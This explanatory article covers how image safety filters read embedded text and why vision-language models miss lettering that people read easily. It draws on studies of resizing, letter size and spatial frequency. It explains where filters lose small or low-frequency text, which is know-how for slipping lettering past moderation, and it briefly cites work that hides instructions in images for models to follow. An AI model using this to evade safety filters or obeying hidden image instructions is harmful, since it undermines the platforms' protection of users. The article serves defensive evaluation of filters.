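# Text that people can read and vision models cannot, and what it means for image safety filters

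## Image safety filters, and what it means that a person can read what a model cannot

An image safety filter checks the pictures going into or out of an online service and blocks or flags those with harmful content. Social platforms run filters on what their users post, and AI companies run them on the pictures that people upload and that their models generate. Some harmful content is written, such as a threat that appears as lettering in a photograph, and a filter that fails to read the lettering can judge only the rest of the photograph. People and computer vision systems fail to read text under different conditions, so the software misses some lettering that a person can read easily.

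One harmless example is a picture with two phrases of equal length on top of each other, SORRY ROBOT in thin sharp outlines and HAPPY HUMAN in soft shading. Most people can read both. İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, made 300 pictures of this kind and asked ten people to type what they could read. The participants got the shaded phrase completely right 96.3% of the time. The researchers also tested six commercial vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text. The models, from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families, usually transcribed the outlined phrase. None of them got the shaded phrase right in more than 1% of the pictures, even when the prompt explained that there were two phrases and described the shading. *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) reports similar failures, in both Chinese and English, on words that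 were cut up or overlapped but that people still read easily.

### Three designs of filter

The simplest design is a classifier that scores the whole image. Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)* describes one that returns the likelihood that a picture is adult, spoof, medical, violent or racy. Such a classifier may react to lettering if its training rewarded that, but it never outputs the words as text that something else could check. *SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) credits classifiers with speed and scale, but criticizes many of them for covering a single domain, such as nudity, and handling new categories badly. When the rules change, the operator usually has to retrain the classifier.

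A second design uses optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns pictures of text into text, to extract the words from an image, then scores them with an ordinary text classifier. *Image Analysis OCR for Data and Content Compliance* (dybe, 2024), a post on a Microsoft blog, describes how Microsoft Purview Communication Compliance extracts text from images in Teams chats and Exchange emails and runs it through the same checks as typed messages. Before that, risky text inside images was a blind spot for compliance staff.

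The weakness of this design is that the text classifier can judge only what the OCR step passes on. *Memes in the Wild* (2021), a study of hateful memes, kept a word only if the OCR software put the probability of having read it correctly at 0.5 or more. This is a sensible way to keep out gibberish, but it also removes words the software only partly read, and the classifier has no sign that they were there. Some commercial filters try to reduce this risk by combining the steps. One from Microsoft runs OCR, analyses the detected words together with the picture and any attached message, and returns a severity level for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm.

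The third design asks a VLM to judge the picture. Google's ShieldGemma Team describes a small open model of this type in *ShieldGemma 2* (2025). The model receives the picture and the text of a safety policy, and is asked whether the picture violates the policy, beginning its answer with "Yes" or "No". The filter then compares the probabilities the model gave to those two words. At the simplest settings, the score is Y / (Y + N), where Y is the probability of "Yes" and N is the probability of "No". If "Yes" has probability 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the score is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. A service that blocks everything above 0.5 would block this picture, and one that blocks only above 0.8 would let it through.

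An operator can rewrite a VLM filter's policy in plain language without retraining the model, though the model may not follow the new policy well. Xu and colleagues judge large general-purpose VLMs too slow and expensive for filtering at scale. They report that small VLMs often do worse than traditional classifiers, and that simply training a VLM on harmful images produces an inefficient filter with disappointing results. Many groups still train VLMs as filters, and *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) compares a long list of them, including Meta's Llama Guard 4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron-3.5-CS.

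Large services combine these designs. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a language model checks each request before a picture is generated, image classifiers screen uploaded pictures, and a multimodal "safety reasoning model" checks all the inputs and then the finished picture. When OpenAI tested the main model on prompts written to provoke violations, 1.09% of them led to an unsafe picture reaching the user. That figure covers all the layers and every kind of harm, so it doesn't measure how well any one layer reads text. Single-purpose classifiers also still exist, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a model card for one that looks only for child sexual abuse material.

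### From pixels to an answer

Before a VLM processes an uploaded picture, software resizes it and cuts it into small square patches. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that using patches could match the best image-recognition networks of the time. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes the usual next steps. The model flattens each patch into a list of numbers. A vision encoder, the part of the VLM that turns pixels into numbers the language part can use, then refines each list using all the other patches. The language model receives the resulting lists, called visual tokens, along with the words of the question, and generates an answer one text token at a time.

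The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives the exact resizing rule for most of the recent open models from Google DeepMind's Gemma Team, so a reader can work out how a particular picture would be resized. One example is a screenshot 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high, with a budget of at most 280 tokens.

1. The software shrinks the screenshot to fit the budget and rounds each side down to a multiple of 48 pixels. The result is 1,056 by 576.
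2. It cuts this into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which makes 66 columns and 36 rows, or 2,376 patches.
3. The vision encoder processes all the patches, and a pooling step combines each block of three by three into one token. That leaves 264 tokens.
4. The language model receives the 264 tokens and the question, and answers.

A letter that was 20 pixels tall in the screenshot is less than 11 pixels tall when it reaches the encoder. With the largest budget, 1,120 tokens, the same rule enlarges the screenshot slightly and the letter comes out at 22 pixels. Losing detail hurts reading far more than most other tasks people give these models. In the report, cutting the budget from 1,120 tokens to 280 raised the largest model's error score on a document-reading test from 0.131 to 0.201 and lowered its score on questions about infographics from 92.0 to 82.8. Its score on MMMU Pro, a test of general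 knowledge with pictures, fell by about one point.

What a model receives from the same uploaded file differs from product to product. Gemma 3 squeezes every picture into a square of 896 by 896 pixels. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), it then divides the square into 4,096 patches and averages these down to 256 tokens. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) acknowledges that the squeezing can make text unreadable, and offers an optional step that cuts the picture into crops and enlarges them. This matters for filters because Google built ShieldGemma 2 on Gemma 3. Of the two models tested in *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), LLaVA-1.5 shrinks pictures to 336 pixels a side and makes 576 tokens, while InternVL3.5 takes 448 pixels a side but makes only 256. Qwen3-VL accepts pictures at their own resolution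 and varies the number of tokens, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). One of the Gemma 4 models has no vision encoder and feeds patches of 48 by 48 pixels almost directly to the language model.

### Size, detail and accuracy

For a model, the natural measure of a letter is its height in pixels after resizing. For a person it is visual angle, the angle the letter takes up at the eye, because that determines the size of its image on the retina. Legge and Bigelow (2011), in *Does print size matter for reading?*, give the conversion:

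angle in degrees = 57.3 × letter height ÷ viewing distance

A newspaper "x" 1.4 millimetres high covers 0.2 degrees of visual angle at 40 centimetres and 0.4 degrees at 20. Converting a letter's height from pixels to degrees requires the size of the screen's pixels as well as the viewing distance. On a monitor with pixels 0.25 millimetres across, a 12-pixel letter is 3 millimetres high and covers about 0.29 degrees at 60 centimetres. A person can double that angle by leaning in to 30 centimetres, but the letter is still 12 pixels high for the model.

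Spatial frequency describes how finely light and dark alternate. Ten pairs of light and dark stripes across two degrees of visual angle make five cycles per degree. Vision scientists also count cycles per letter. A capital E, with three dark bars and two light gaps, has about two and a half cycles from top to bottom. Moving away from a letter raises its cycles per degree but doesn't change its cycles per letter. Fine edges have high frequencies and broad shading has low ones, so in the opening picture the outlined phrase is mostly high-frequency and the shaded phrase is mostly low-frequency.

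To find where reading fails, an experimenter varies one property in steps and plots the share of correct answers as a psychometric curve. The threshold is the value at which the curve crosses a chosen level. If, for example, a person names 10% of letters correctly at 4 pixels, 50% at 6 and 90% at 8, the threshold at the 50% level is 6 pixels. *Resolution deficits drive simulator sickness and compromise reading performance in virtual environments* (2026) defines reading acuity, which is also a threshold, as the smallest print a person can read without significant errors.

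The same method works on models. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) shows VLMs patterns of varying contrast, plots the share of "yes" answers for each spatial frequency, and takes the 50% point as the threshold. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) fits such curves to the responses of people and image classifiers to the same pictures, which blend a duck into a rabbit. The threshold level is a convention and has to suit the task. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) uses 75% because its test has two options, so guessing alone would score 50%. Someone typing out a phrase has almost no chance of guessing it, so 50% is reasonable for that task.

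Exact match accepts a reading only if the whole text is right. İncidelen and colleagues ignored capitals and extra spaces, so "happy human" would pass for "HAPPY HUMAN", but "HAPPY HUMAM" would score zero because one letter is wrong. A model at 0% exact match may therefore still have recognized part of a word, which might be enough for a filter to flag the image. İncidelen and colleagues found that models sometimes got a few letters of the shaded phrase and filled in the rest, though more often the second phrase a model produced had nothing to do with the picture.

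### The human-only zone

A human-only zone is a range of viewing conditions in which people read the text with high accuracy and a named model reads it with low accuracy. The cut-offs are a matter of choice, and this section uses 90% for people and 10% for the model as an illustration. At 512 by 512 pixels, the shaded phrases easily meet both, since people read them with 96.3% accuracy and every model with 1% or less.

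The two requirements make the zone narrower than a comparison of thresholds suggests. Suppose the invented reader above reaches 90% at 8 pixels, and an invented model is still at 10% at 9 pixels and reaches 50% at 12. Their thresholds are 6 pixels apart, but the zone runs only from 8 pixels to 9. Below 8 pixels the person makes too many mistakes, and above 9 the model reads too much.

A zone always belongs to a particular model. A result for GPT-5.6 is no evidence about the OCR software in another company's filter, and it may not hold for the next GPT. It belongs to an image pipeline as well. When İncidelen and colleagues shrank their pictures to 64 by 64 pixels, the outlines vanished, and the same models that had failed on the shaded phrases got between 93.7% and 100% of them right. People scored 98.7%. The phrases and the models were the same, and the zone was gone. (Shrinking is no general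 cure, since it destroys small lettering.)

How people view the images also matters, and there is less evidence about this. The ten participants had no time limit and could sit at any distance, so they could squint, step back or look again. Their 96.3% is a fair measure of how well a patient reader can read these pictures. Someone scrolling past on a phone might do much worse, but the study did not test that.

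A similar-looking failure is the reverse gap, in which a model responds to changes in an image that people do not notice. İncidelen and colleagues cite work by Chetan Pathade, who hid instructions in images so that models read and followed them while people saw nothing unusual. This reverses the requirements, because human accuracy must be low and model accuracy high, and the hidden text is meant for the model rather than a person.

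The other case is a model that reads the text correctly but judges it wrongly. Unlike a transcription, a safety verdict is right or wrong only under a particular policy. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, labelled one set of images under five policies, and the share that counted as unsafe ranged from 0% under the most permissive to 59% under the strictest. A filter can also read every word but miss what the words mean next to the picture, a problem the ShieldGemma Team say is beyond what their model can handle. A transcript helps to tell misreading from misjudgement. If the model can transcribe the text but still wrongly passes the image, better reading would not have prevented the mistake. A filter that returns only "Yes" or "No" gives no transcript, so a wrong "No" could be either kind of mistake.

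## Letter size: how much detail a reader needs

People with normal sight read letters of very different sizes at almost the same speed. In *Psychophysics of Reading*, Legge, Rubin and Luebker (1987) asked people to read aloud lines of text that drifted across a monitor, and raised the drift speed until the readers made mistakes. People read fastest, at about 350 words a minute, when the letters were between 0.25 and 2 degrees of visual angle wide. Legge and Bigelow give a range of 0.2 to 2 degrees for the height of a lowercase "x". The two measures are nearly the same because the average lowercase letter in a book typeface is about as wide as its "x" is high. The print in most books and newspapers is within this range.

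People can still read smaller letters, but slowly. Legge and Cheung, in a 2004 summary for display engineers also titled *Psychophysics of Reading*, put the limit of normal sight at about 0.08 degrees or a little less. On a monitor with pixels 0.25 millimetres across, viewed from 60 centimetres, comfortable reading starts at an x-height of about 8 pixels, and the limit is near 3 or 4. Leaning in to 30 centimetres halves both numbers as far as eyesight is concerned, but a letter 2 pixels high may not contain enough detail to identify it.

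Contrast matters surprisingly little, except for small letters. Legge and colleagues measured it as

contrast = (L − D) ÷ (L + D)

where L is the luminance of the lightest part of the text and D that of the darkest. Black on white comes close to 1, and grey on slightly darker grey close to 0. With letters 1 degree wide, cutting the contrast from 0.96 to 0.10 lowered two readers' speed from around 300 words a minute to nearly 200. With letters of 0.25 degrees, a tenfold cut slowed one of them about fourfold and left the other unable to read at all. In a separate test on single letters, the smallest letter people could identify grew roughly with the inverse square root of contrast, so text with a quarter of the contrast had to be nearly twice as large. Any single figure for the smallest text a person can read therefore assumes strong contrast.

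### Blur and the four-sample rule

Vision scientists blur letters to find out how much detail a reader needs. In the first paper of the *Psychophysics of Reading* series, Legge, Pelli and colleagues (1985) put a sheet of ground glass between the reader and a television screen. The glass removed fine detail but let coarse shading through, and its distance from the screen set the amount of blur. Reading speed rose with the amount of detail up to about 2 cycles per letter, then stayed flat. This held for letters from 0.09 to 12 degrees wide, so the detail needed per letter doesn't depend on the letter's size at the eye.

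Two cycles across a letter need at least four samples, or pixels, because each cycle needs one sample on its dark stripe and one on its light stripe. With two cycles from top to bottom as well, the letter needs a grid of at least 4 by 4. The general rule is the sampling theorem: a pattern with no detail finer than n cycles needs 2n samples. Four samples may not be enough, because samples that fall on the borders between stripes all record the same grey. A capital E has two and a half cycles from top to bottom, so it needs five rows.

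Legge and colleagues checked this by covering the screen with a black sheet full of small holes. Letters 0.1 degrees wide needed only about 4 by 4 holes each, while letters 24 degrees wide needed more than 20 by 20. They attribute the difference to false fine detail added by the sampling. The eye's optics blur this detail away when letters are tiny, but when letters are large it stays visible and interferes with them. They suggest that deliberately blurring a coarse display could make large text easier to read. Blurring should also help a human moderator who enlarges a thumbnail and sees hard-edged blocks.

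Ohnishi and Oda (2020), in *Unresolvable Pixels Contribute to Character Legibility*, found that readers could make out characters at lower contrast when the characters had more dots. This was surprising because six dots each way should be enough if people need only the detail between 1 and 3 cycles per letter. The extra dots helped because they strengthened the detail in that range, and the finer detail they added was not important.

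The figure of 2 cycles may be too high. Kwon and Legge (2012), in *Spatial-frequency requirements for reading revisited*, blurred text by computer and showed seven people sentences one word at a time. The participants read 116 words a minute at 0.8 cycles per letter, 790 at 2.5 and 831 with no blur. Reading speed levelled off at about 1.34 cycles per letter, which by the sampling theorem is a little under three samples across a letter. Kwon and Legge tried a different blur filter and text layout to explain the gap from the 1985 result, but still got between 1.27 and 1.34, and the gap remains unexplained.

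Naming a single letter takes even less detail. In Kwon and Legge (2011), *Spatial-frequency cutoff requirements for pattern recognition in central and peripheral vision*, 18 students identified 80% of lowercase letters at a cutoff of 0.90 cycles per letter and 80% of capitals at 1.14. The lowercase figure corresponds to a grid of less than 2 by 2 samples. If each sample could only be black or white, a 2 by 2 grid could form only 16 patterns, too few for 26 letters. People can still identify the letters because the samples can be shades of grey, but they need enough contrast to tell the shades apart.

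Kwon and Legge (2013), in *Higher-contrast requirements for recognizing low-pass–filtered letters*, measured how much. Recognizing an unblurred lowercase letter took 1.4 times the contrast needed to notice that a letter was there. At 0.9 cycles it took 8.9 times as much. A mathematical model that makes the best possible use of the image showed a similar rise, so the cause is the information missing from the letters, and any reader would face it. (Experiments that add noise to one frequency band at a time ask a different question, which part of the available detail people rely on.)

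### What current models can read

In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) tested seven VLMs with something like an optician's letter chart. Each picture showed a random five-character code in black on a small white label, against a plain grey canvas. A thick red ring marked the label so that the test measured how well models read the code, not whether they could find it. The codes used 22 letters and digits, excluding look-alikes such as O and 0. The capitals came in ten heights from 4 to 128 pixels, and the canvases were 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,000 pixels wide. With 20 codes for each combination of height and width, most models read 800 pictures at each setting. A reading counted as correct only if all five characters were right. The table gives the capital height, in pixels of the original picture, at which each model read half the codes correctly with default or equivalent settings.

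| Model | 1,024 wide | 2,048 wide | 4,096 wide | 8,000 wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 14.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.8 | 4.9 | 8.2 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 to 6 | 4.2 | 4 to 6 | rejected |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4 to 6 | rejected |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 15.1 |

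On the smallest canvas, every model needed 6 pixels or less. The rise to the right comes mostly from what the services do to large pictures:

- Newer Claude models shrink a picture until its long side is at most 2,576 pixels and it fits into 4,784 tokens of 28 by 28 pixels. A photo of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels comes out at 2,212 by 1,659.
- Gemini turns a picture into at most 1,120 tokens by default. Google does not publish how many pixels a token covers, but the results suggest that Gemini 3.8 Flash keeps a long side of about 2,300 to 2,600 pixels.
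- OpenAI's default leaves the picture at full size, but rejects it if it needs more than 30,000 patches of 32 by 32 pixels. An optional setting shrinks it to 2,500 patches.
- The service that hosts Qwen allows 16,384 tokens of 32 by 32 pixels, so it shrinks only very large pictures.

These are general-purpose services, and a safety filter from the same company may resize pictures differently. If a filter returns an error on a huge picture, the operator has to decide whether to publish the picture unchecked.

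For Claude, the shrinking explains nearly all of the rise. The largest canvas also shrinks by a factor of 3.6, to 2,212 pixels wide, so Sonnet's 12.0-pixel capitals are about 3.3 pixels tall when they reach the model, and Haiku's 14.4-pixel capitals are about 4.0. On the smallest canvas, which Claude receives at full size, Sonnet needed 4.2 pixels and Haiku 4.7. Vohra and Xu also ran Claude with its older size limit, which leaves 1.74 times fewer pixels per side on the two largest canvases. If shrinking were the only cause, letters would have to be 1.74 times taller. On the largest canvas, they had to be 1.73 times taller for Haiku and 1.78 times for Sonnet, but on the 4,096-pixel canvas they had to be only about 1.55 times taller for both.

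Qwen fits this account less well. It received the three smaller canvases whole, but its readable size still rose from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels. A small label in a large picture is harder for it to read even when no pixels are missing, and the study doesn't establish why.

Vohra and Xu tested no people, so a comparison with human readers can only be rough. A model that gets the whole five-character code right half the time gets each character right about 87% of the time, if its errors are independent. Claude reached that level with 3 to 5 pixels per capital. People named 80% of capitals with detail equivalent to about 2.3 samples, but those letters were large and smoothly blurred, which probably made them easier to read than letters made of two or three actual pixels. So on clean print, the best models come close to the limit set by the detail in the image.

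The bigger difference is that a person can zoom in on a shrunken picture, while a model that gets only one shrunken copy can't. Screens shrink pictures for people as well. A picture 8,000 pixels wide is shrunk 4.2 times to fit a monitor 1,920 pixels wide, which leaves a 12-pixel letter less than 3 pixels tall. A person who notices the smudge can enlarge it until the letter is readable.

### Filmed text is harder

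Black codes on a white label are an easy case. For *Hawkeye*, Tang and Shin (2026) paid people to film objects with text on them, such as food packaging and books, while walking backwards for about eight seconds. The first frame of each video supplies the correct text, and later frames show the same text getting smaller and blurrier. The median text height fell from 28.0 pixels in the first frame to 10.9 in the last.

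On these frames, the models' accuracy began to fall at a text height of about 20 pixels. On clean, computer-generated letter charts, most of the models got at least 90% of characters right at about 5 pixels, though GPT-4o's limit was 7.2 pixels. Resizing probably explains little of this fourfold difference, since every model received a crop that showed only the object. Motion blur, poor focus, video compression and awkward angles are more likely causes. Each model had one attempt and could not zoom in. Tang and Shin note that letting models examine an image in several steps raises accuracy substantially but takes one to seven minutes per image, which is too slow for most filtering.

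Dedicated OCR software did much worse than VLMs once the picture deteriorated. The study scored transcripts from 0 to 1 by how well their words matched the correct ones, ignoring order. On the sharp first frames, Google's OCR service scored 0.82, close to the 0.89 scored by the smaller of Tang and Shin's two models. Over all frames, that model scored 0.73, while the OCR programs EasyOCR and Tesseract scored 0.30 and 0.16. A filter that relied on either program would pass very little of this text to its text classifier.

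Tang and Shin made their Hawkeye models by training two small versions of Qwen3-VL on 6,734 of the filmed frames. On text of 20 pixels or less, training raised the score by 14.2 points out of 100 for the 4-billion-parameter version and 9.9 for the 8-billion one. The larger version then beat GPT-6 Astra and two other leading models by 3.7 to 6.0 points on these frames. But on still photos, which it had not trained on, it scored 0.655 against GPT-6 Astra's 0.773.

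The frames were the same before and after training, so some of the original failure must have come from the model. Two findings suggest that Hawkeye did more than learn to guess better. The trained models made up fewer words, with the smaller one going from 1.83 invented words for every correct word on the object to 0.80. On small text, their attention also moved from the large print towards fine print that the untrained versions had skipped. Guessing may still explain part of the improvement, because "Nutrition Facts" usually comes before "Calories", and some training transcripts included words that were no longer visible in the frame. These results don't establish that some text is readable only by people, because people may also be unable to read a 10-pixel word smeared by motion.

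### A resolution budget for a filter

An operator can use these figures to work out what text a filter has any chance of reading. If the software keeps a picture's proportions, the calculation is

height received = original height × input width ÷ picture width

If a filter shrinks a photo of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels to 224 pixels wide, a capital letter that was 16 pixels tall becomes 16 × 224 ÷ 4,000 = 0.9 pixels tall, which is too small to read. When the same photo fills the width of a 1,920-pixel monitor, the letter is 7.7 pixels tall. On the monitor described earlier, that is about 0.18 degrees at 60 centimetres, which is small, but a person can read it without zooming.

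The next table repeats the calculation for larger inputs. It also shows how tall text must be in the original photo to be 5 pixels tall in the model's input, roughly the limit for clean text, or 20 pixels, where accuracy on filmed text begins to drop.

| Input width | 16-pixel capital arrives as | Original height needed, clean text | Original height needed, filmed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 0.9 | 89 | 357 |
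| 336 | 1.3 | 60 | 238 |
| 896 | 3.6 | 22 | 89 |
| 2,212 | 8.8 | 9 | 36 |

It is often unclear which row applies to a real filter. Image classifiers have traditionally used 224 pixels. LLaVA-1.5 uses 336, and Gemma 3, on which Google built ShieldGemma 2, uses 896. Gemma 3 squeezes pictures into a square, so letters from a wide photo are a little taller than in the table, but no wider. The last row is for Claude. *KidsNanny* (2026), a paper about a child-safety filter, names several other moderation models, including classifiers from AdamCodd, FalconsAI and Freepik and a VLM called LlavaGuard, but doesn't give their input sizes. It also argues that such classifiers cannot detect threats in embedded text at all. If so, a larger input would not be enough.

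Operators can measure their filter's limits. *Res-Bench* (2025) presents a set of tests that identify the resolutions at which VLMs begin to fail. The paper urges developers to use the tests to find and fix weaknesses before others exploit them.

### What tiling and zooming recover

The obvious remedy is to send the picture in pieces. Vohra and Xu tried this on 601 multiple-choice questions about small details in large photos. They cut each photo into four tiles, or nine if it was at least 4,000 pixels long, and sent the tiles with an overview. Neighbouring tiles overlapped by a tenth. Accuracy rose by 11.1 to 14.5 percentage points for Claude and Gemini, with Sonnet going from 72.4% to 83.5%. GPT-6.1 Sol went from 50.7% to 83.7%, mainly because the tiles were small enough for OpenAI's service to accept. Gemini's highest resolution setting added only about 4 to 5 points.

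They also tried a two-step zoom, in which the model views the whole photo, selects a region, and then receives that region cropped from the original. This used about 40% as many image tokens as tiling. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 83.0% with zoom and 80.5% with tiles, while Sonnet scored 81.0% with zoom and 83.5% with tiles. Zoom may suit filters less well than these scores suggest, because each question specified what to look for, and a filter gets no advance indication that an image contains text. Tiling covers the whole picture even if the model has detected no sign of text.

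Covering the whole image can take a lot of computation. To keep the 16-pixel capital at 5 pixels, a filter with a 224-pixel input can use tiles at most 16 ÷ 5 × 224 = 717 pixels wide. The 4,000 by 3,000 photo then needs six columns and five rows, or 30 tiles, before any overlap. With an 896-pixel input, four tiles are enough. That may be practical for a fast classifier. *KidsNanny* reports that LlavaGuard takes more than four seconds per image, so even four tiles would be slow.

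Tiling only when the first look fails would use fewer tokens, but it requires the model to detect the failure. Vohra and Xu examined the questions that a model got right with tiles and wrong without them. In about half of these cases, Claude and Gemini both replied that they couldn't tell. In the rest, Claude usually reported low confidence, so confident wrong answers made up only 5% to 9% of all its cases, compared with 43% to 48% for Gemini. Tiling only after an unsure reply brought Claude within 1.4 points of its score with every photo tiled, using 62% to 70% of the tokens. This method worked less well on Gemini.

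The format of the question seems to affect whether models guess at text they cannot read. When asked to transcribe codes that were far too small, the models rarely gave a transcript, and never a correct one. But they can always guess the answer to a multiple-choice question, or a filter's "Yes" or "No". Asking for a transcript before the verdict should make it easier to notice text the model could not read.

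*VModA* (2025), a moderation system built around a VLM, sharpens the picture with a separate model, detects regions of interest, and sends enlarged regions along with the whole picture, because harmful content may otherwise be too small. It also asks the VLM whether the image contains text and, if the answer is yes, asks for a transcript. The first question is a weak point because, if shrinking has already erased the lettering, the VLM may answer no, and then the system never asks for the transcript.

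### How much of the loss is due to shrinking

Shrinking accounts for almost all the accuracy Claude loses on printed codes, but a smaller share of what it loses on photos. For 304 of the 601 photo questions, the photo reached Claude at full size, and tiling still raised Haiku's accuracy by 12.2 points and Sonnet's by 5.3. For the other 297, where Claude shrank the photo, tiling raised Haiku's accuracy by 16.8 points and Sonnet's by 17.2. Comparing the two groups suggests that undoing the shrinking was responsible for about two-thirds of Sonnet's gain on the shrunken photos and about a quarter of Haiku's, though this is a rough estimate because the groups contain different photos. Vohra and Xu believe that tiles also help because a small object fills more of each picture. That limitation is in the model, so it would remain even if a service never shrank images.

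Large, clear letters don't remove every difference either. *VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave VLMs the same questions as typed text and as pictures of that text. In a first test with two models, results from pictures were worst with 9-point letters, the smallest size, and best at 32 to 48 points, but even the best fell short of typed text. Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered 76.0% of a set of general-knowledge questions as typed text, 68.5% as pictures with 16-point letters, and 64.5% when those pictures used a handwriting-style font.

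This loss varies widely between models. On the full benchmark, GPT-5.2 lost 11.7 points when it had to read the questions from pictures, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 1.6. An operator whose filter resembles GPT-5.2 could enlarge every letter to a comfortable size and still get worse judgements on text in pictures than on the same words typed into a chat.

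## Spatial frequency: which band of detail people and networks use

People can just recognize blurred lowercase letters that keep only detail up to about 0.9 cycles per letter, but Kwon and Legge note that the best frequency for recognizing letters is considerably higher. A sharp letter contains a wide range of spatial frequencies, and a reader could in principle use any of them. Which ones people use matters for safety filters because noise, patterned backgrounds and compression damage some frequencies more than others. If a filter's model relies on different frequencies from a person, the same damage can stop one from reading the text without affecting the other.

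### Critical-band masking

Critical-band masking is the usual way to find which frequencies an observer uses. It adds noise to one frequency band at a time. Harvey Fletcher devised the method to study hearing, and Solomon and Pelli (1994) applied it to letters in *The visual filter mediating letter identification*. Noise has little effect at frequencies the observer ignores, so the bands where it impairs recognition most are the ones the observer relies on.

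Young and Smithson (2014), in *Critical band masking reveals the effects of optical distortions*, describe a version with three observers and letters 1 degree in size:

1. A letter appears for a fifth of a second without noise. Software adjusts its contrast from trial to trial until the observer names 64% of letters correctly. The energy of the letter at that contrast is the baseline threshold, E₀.
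2. The experimenter adds noise one octave wide, for example from 2.1 to 4.2 cycles per degree, and finds the new threshold, E.
3. The second step is repeated with the noise centred on 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9, 11 and 14 cycles per degree.
4. For each band, the rise in threshold is E⁺ = E − E₀. Dividing it by the density of the noise, N, gives E⁺ ÷ N.
5. A bell-shaped curve fitted to these ratios, on a logarithmic frequency axis, describes the observer's filter. Its peak is the centre frequency.

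This works if the threshold rises in proportion to the noise that passes through the observer's filter. E⁺ ÷ N is then large where the filter passes a lot of noise and near zero where it passes almost none.

Another version uses noise that contains every frequency up to a cut-off, and raises the cut-off in steps. According to Oruc, Landy and Pelli (2005), in *Masking reveals channels for second-order letters*, the filter is then the slope of the threshold curve:

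gain at a frequency ∝ change in E⁺ ÷ change in cut-off frequency

Suppose that raising the cut-off from 1 to 2 cycles per letter adds 10 units to the threshold, from 2 to 3 adds 50, from 3 to 4 adds 30, and from 4 to 5 adds 5. The filter is then most sensitive between 2 and 3 cycles per letter and lets through very little above 4.

Solomon and Pelli found that people identify letters through a single band of spatial frequencies, centred at about 3 cycles per letter and one to two octaves wide. A one-octave band runs from 2.1 to 4.2 cycles per letter, and a two-octave band from 1.5 to 6. The lower limit was odd because the coarser detail below it is also useful. Their ideal observer, a mathematical model that makes the best possible use of the image, relied on low frequencies and had no such limit. Young and Smithson got a similar result with a model that compares each letter with stored templates.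 Removing the lowest frequencies made the letters hardest to tell apart.

Parish and Sperling (1991) compared people with an ideal detector on capital letters filtered into bands two octaves wide, to measure how much of the available information people use. Human efficiency was zero in the lowest bands, reached 0.42 at 1.5 cycles per letter height, and fell to about 0.10 in the highest band.

The width of the human band is much less certain than its existence. In *Effect of luminance noise on the object frequencies mediating letter identification*, Hall, Wang and colleagues (2014) measured it three ways, with three of the researchers as observers. For letters about 1.3 degrees high, the width was 0.67 octaves when they filtered the letters, 1.1 when they also added white noise, and 2.1 when they left the letters whole and filtered the noise instead. The centre varied less, from 2.2 to 3.2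 cycles per letter. Any comparison between people and networks therefore has to use the same method for both.

### The band moves with letter size

*Letter identification is not scale invariant!* (1997) reports that the centre of the band changes more slowly than the size of the letters, which implies that people don't use the same parts of a letter in small and large print. The study covered letters from 0.07 to 10 degrees in several typefaces and in Chinese, and Najib Majaj and colleagues published the detailed version in 2002. Solomon and Pelli had thought that the centre, in cycles per letter, was the same at all sizes, and Parish and Sperling had found equal efficiency over a 32-fold range of frequencies at the eye.

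Their rule uses stroke frequency, the number of strokes that a horizontal line through a letter crosses, divided by the letter's width and averaged over the alphabet. Young and Smithson give it as

centre ÷ 10 = (stroke frequency ÷ 10)^(2/3)

with the centre in cycles per degree and the stroke frequency in strokes per degree. Their Courier letters had 1.57 strokes per degree at a size of 1 degree. Dividing by 10 gives 0.157, raising that to the power of 2/3 gives 0.291, and multiplying by 10 gives 2.91 cycles per degree. Since the letter covers 1 degree, that is also 2.91 cycles per letter. The table repeats the calculation for the same typeface at other sizes.

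| Letter size | Strokes per degree | Centre, cycles per degree | Centre, cycles per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125° | 12.56 | 11.6 | 1.5 |
| 1° | 1.57 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 8° | 0.20 | 0.7 | 5.8 |

When a letter is eight times larger, people rely on detail at twice as many cycles per letter. They use the broad strokes of small letters and more of the edges of large ones. The rule is only approximate. The band that Young and Smithson's observers used was centred on average at 3.6 cycles per letter, not the 2.9 the rule predicts, and the centre dropped to 2.3 when the letters were out of focus.

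As people move closer to a picture, they start to rely on finer parts of the letters in it.

### A channel, or a side effect of eyesight

Majaj and colleagues explained their results with a channel, a filter in the visual system that the letter's strokes select. Chung, Legge and Tjan (2002), in *Spatial-frequency characteristics of letter identification in central and peripheral vision*, argue that no such selection is necessary. In their account, two ordinary facts produce what looks like a channel. Some frequencies in a letter tell us more than others about which letter it is, and the eye is more sensitive to some frequencies than to others. Multiplying the two gives

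sensitivity to the letter = contrast sensitivity × information about the letter

at each frequency. The information curve for their typeface peaks at 2.07 cycles per letter and is about four octaves wide. Contrast sensitivity, measured in one of their observers, peaks near 2.9 cycles per degree. Their product is a narrower hump, usually two to three octaves wide, which they call a "phantom" channel.

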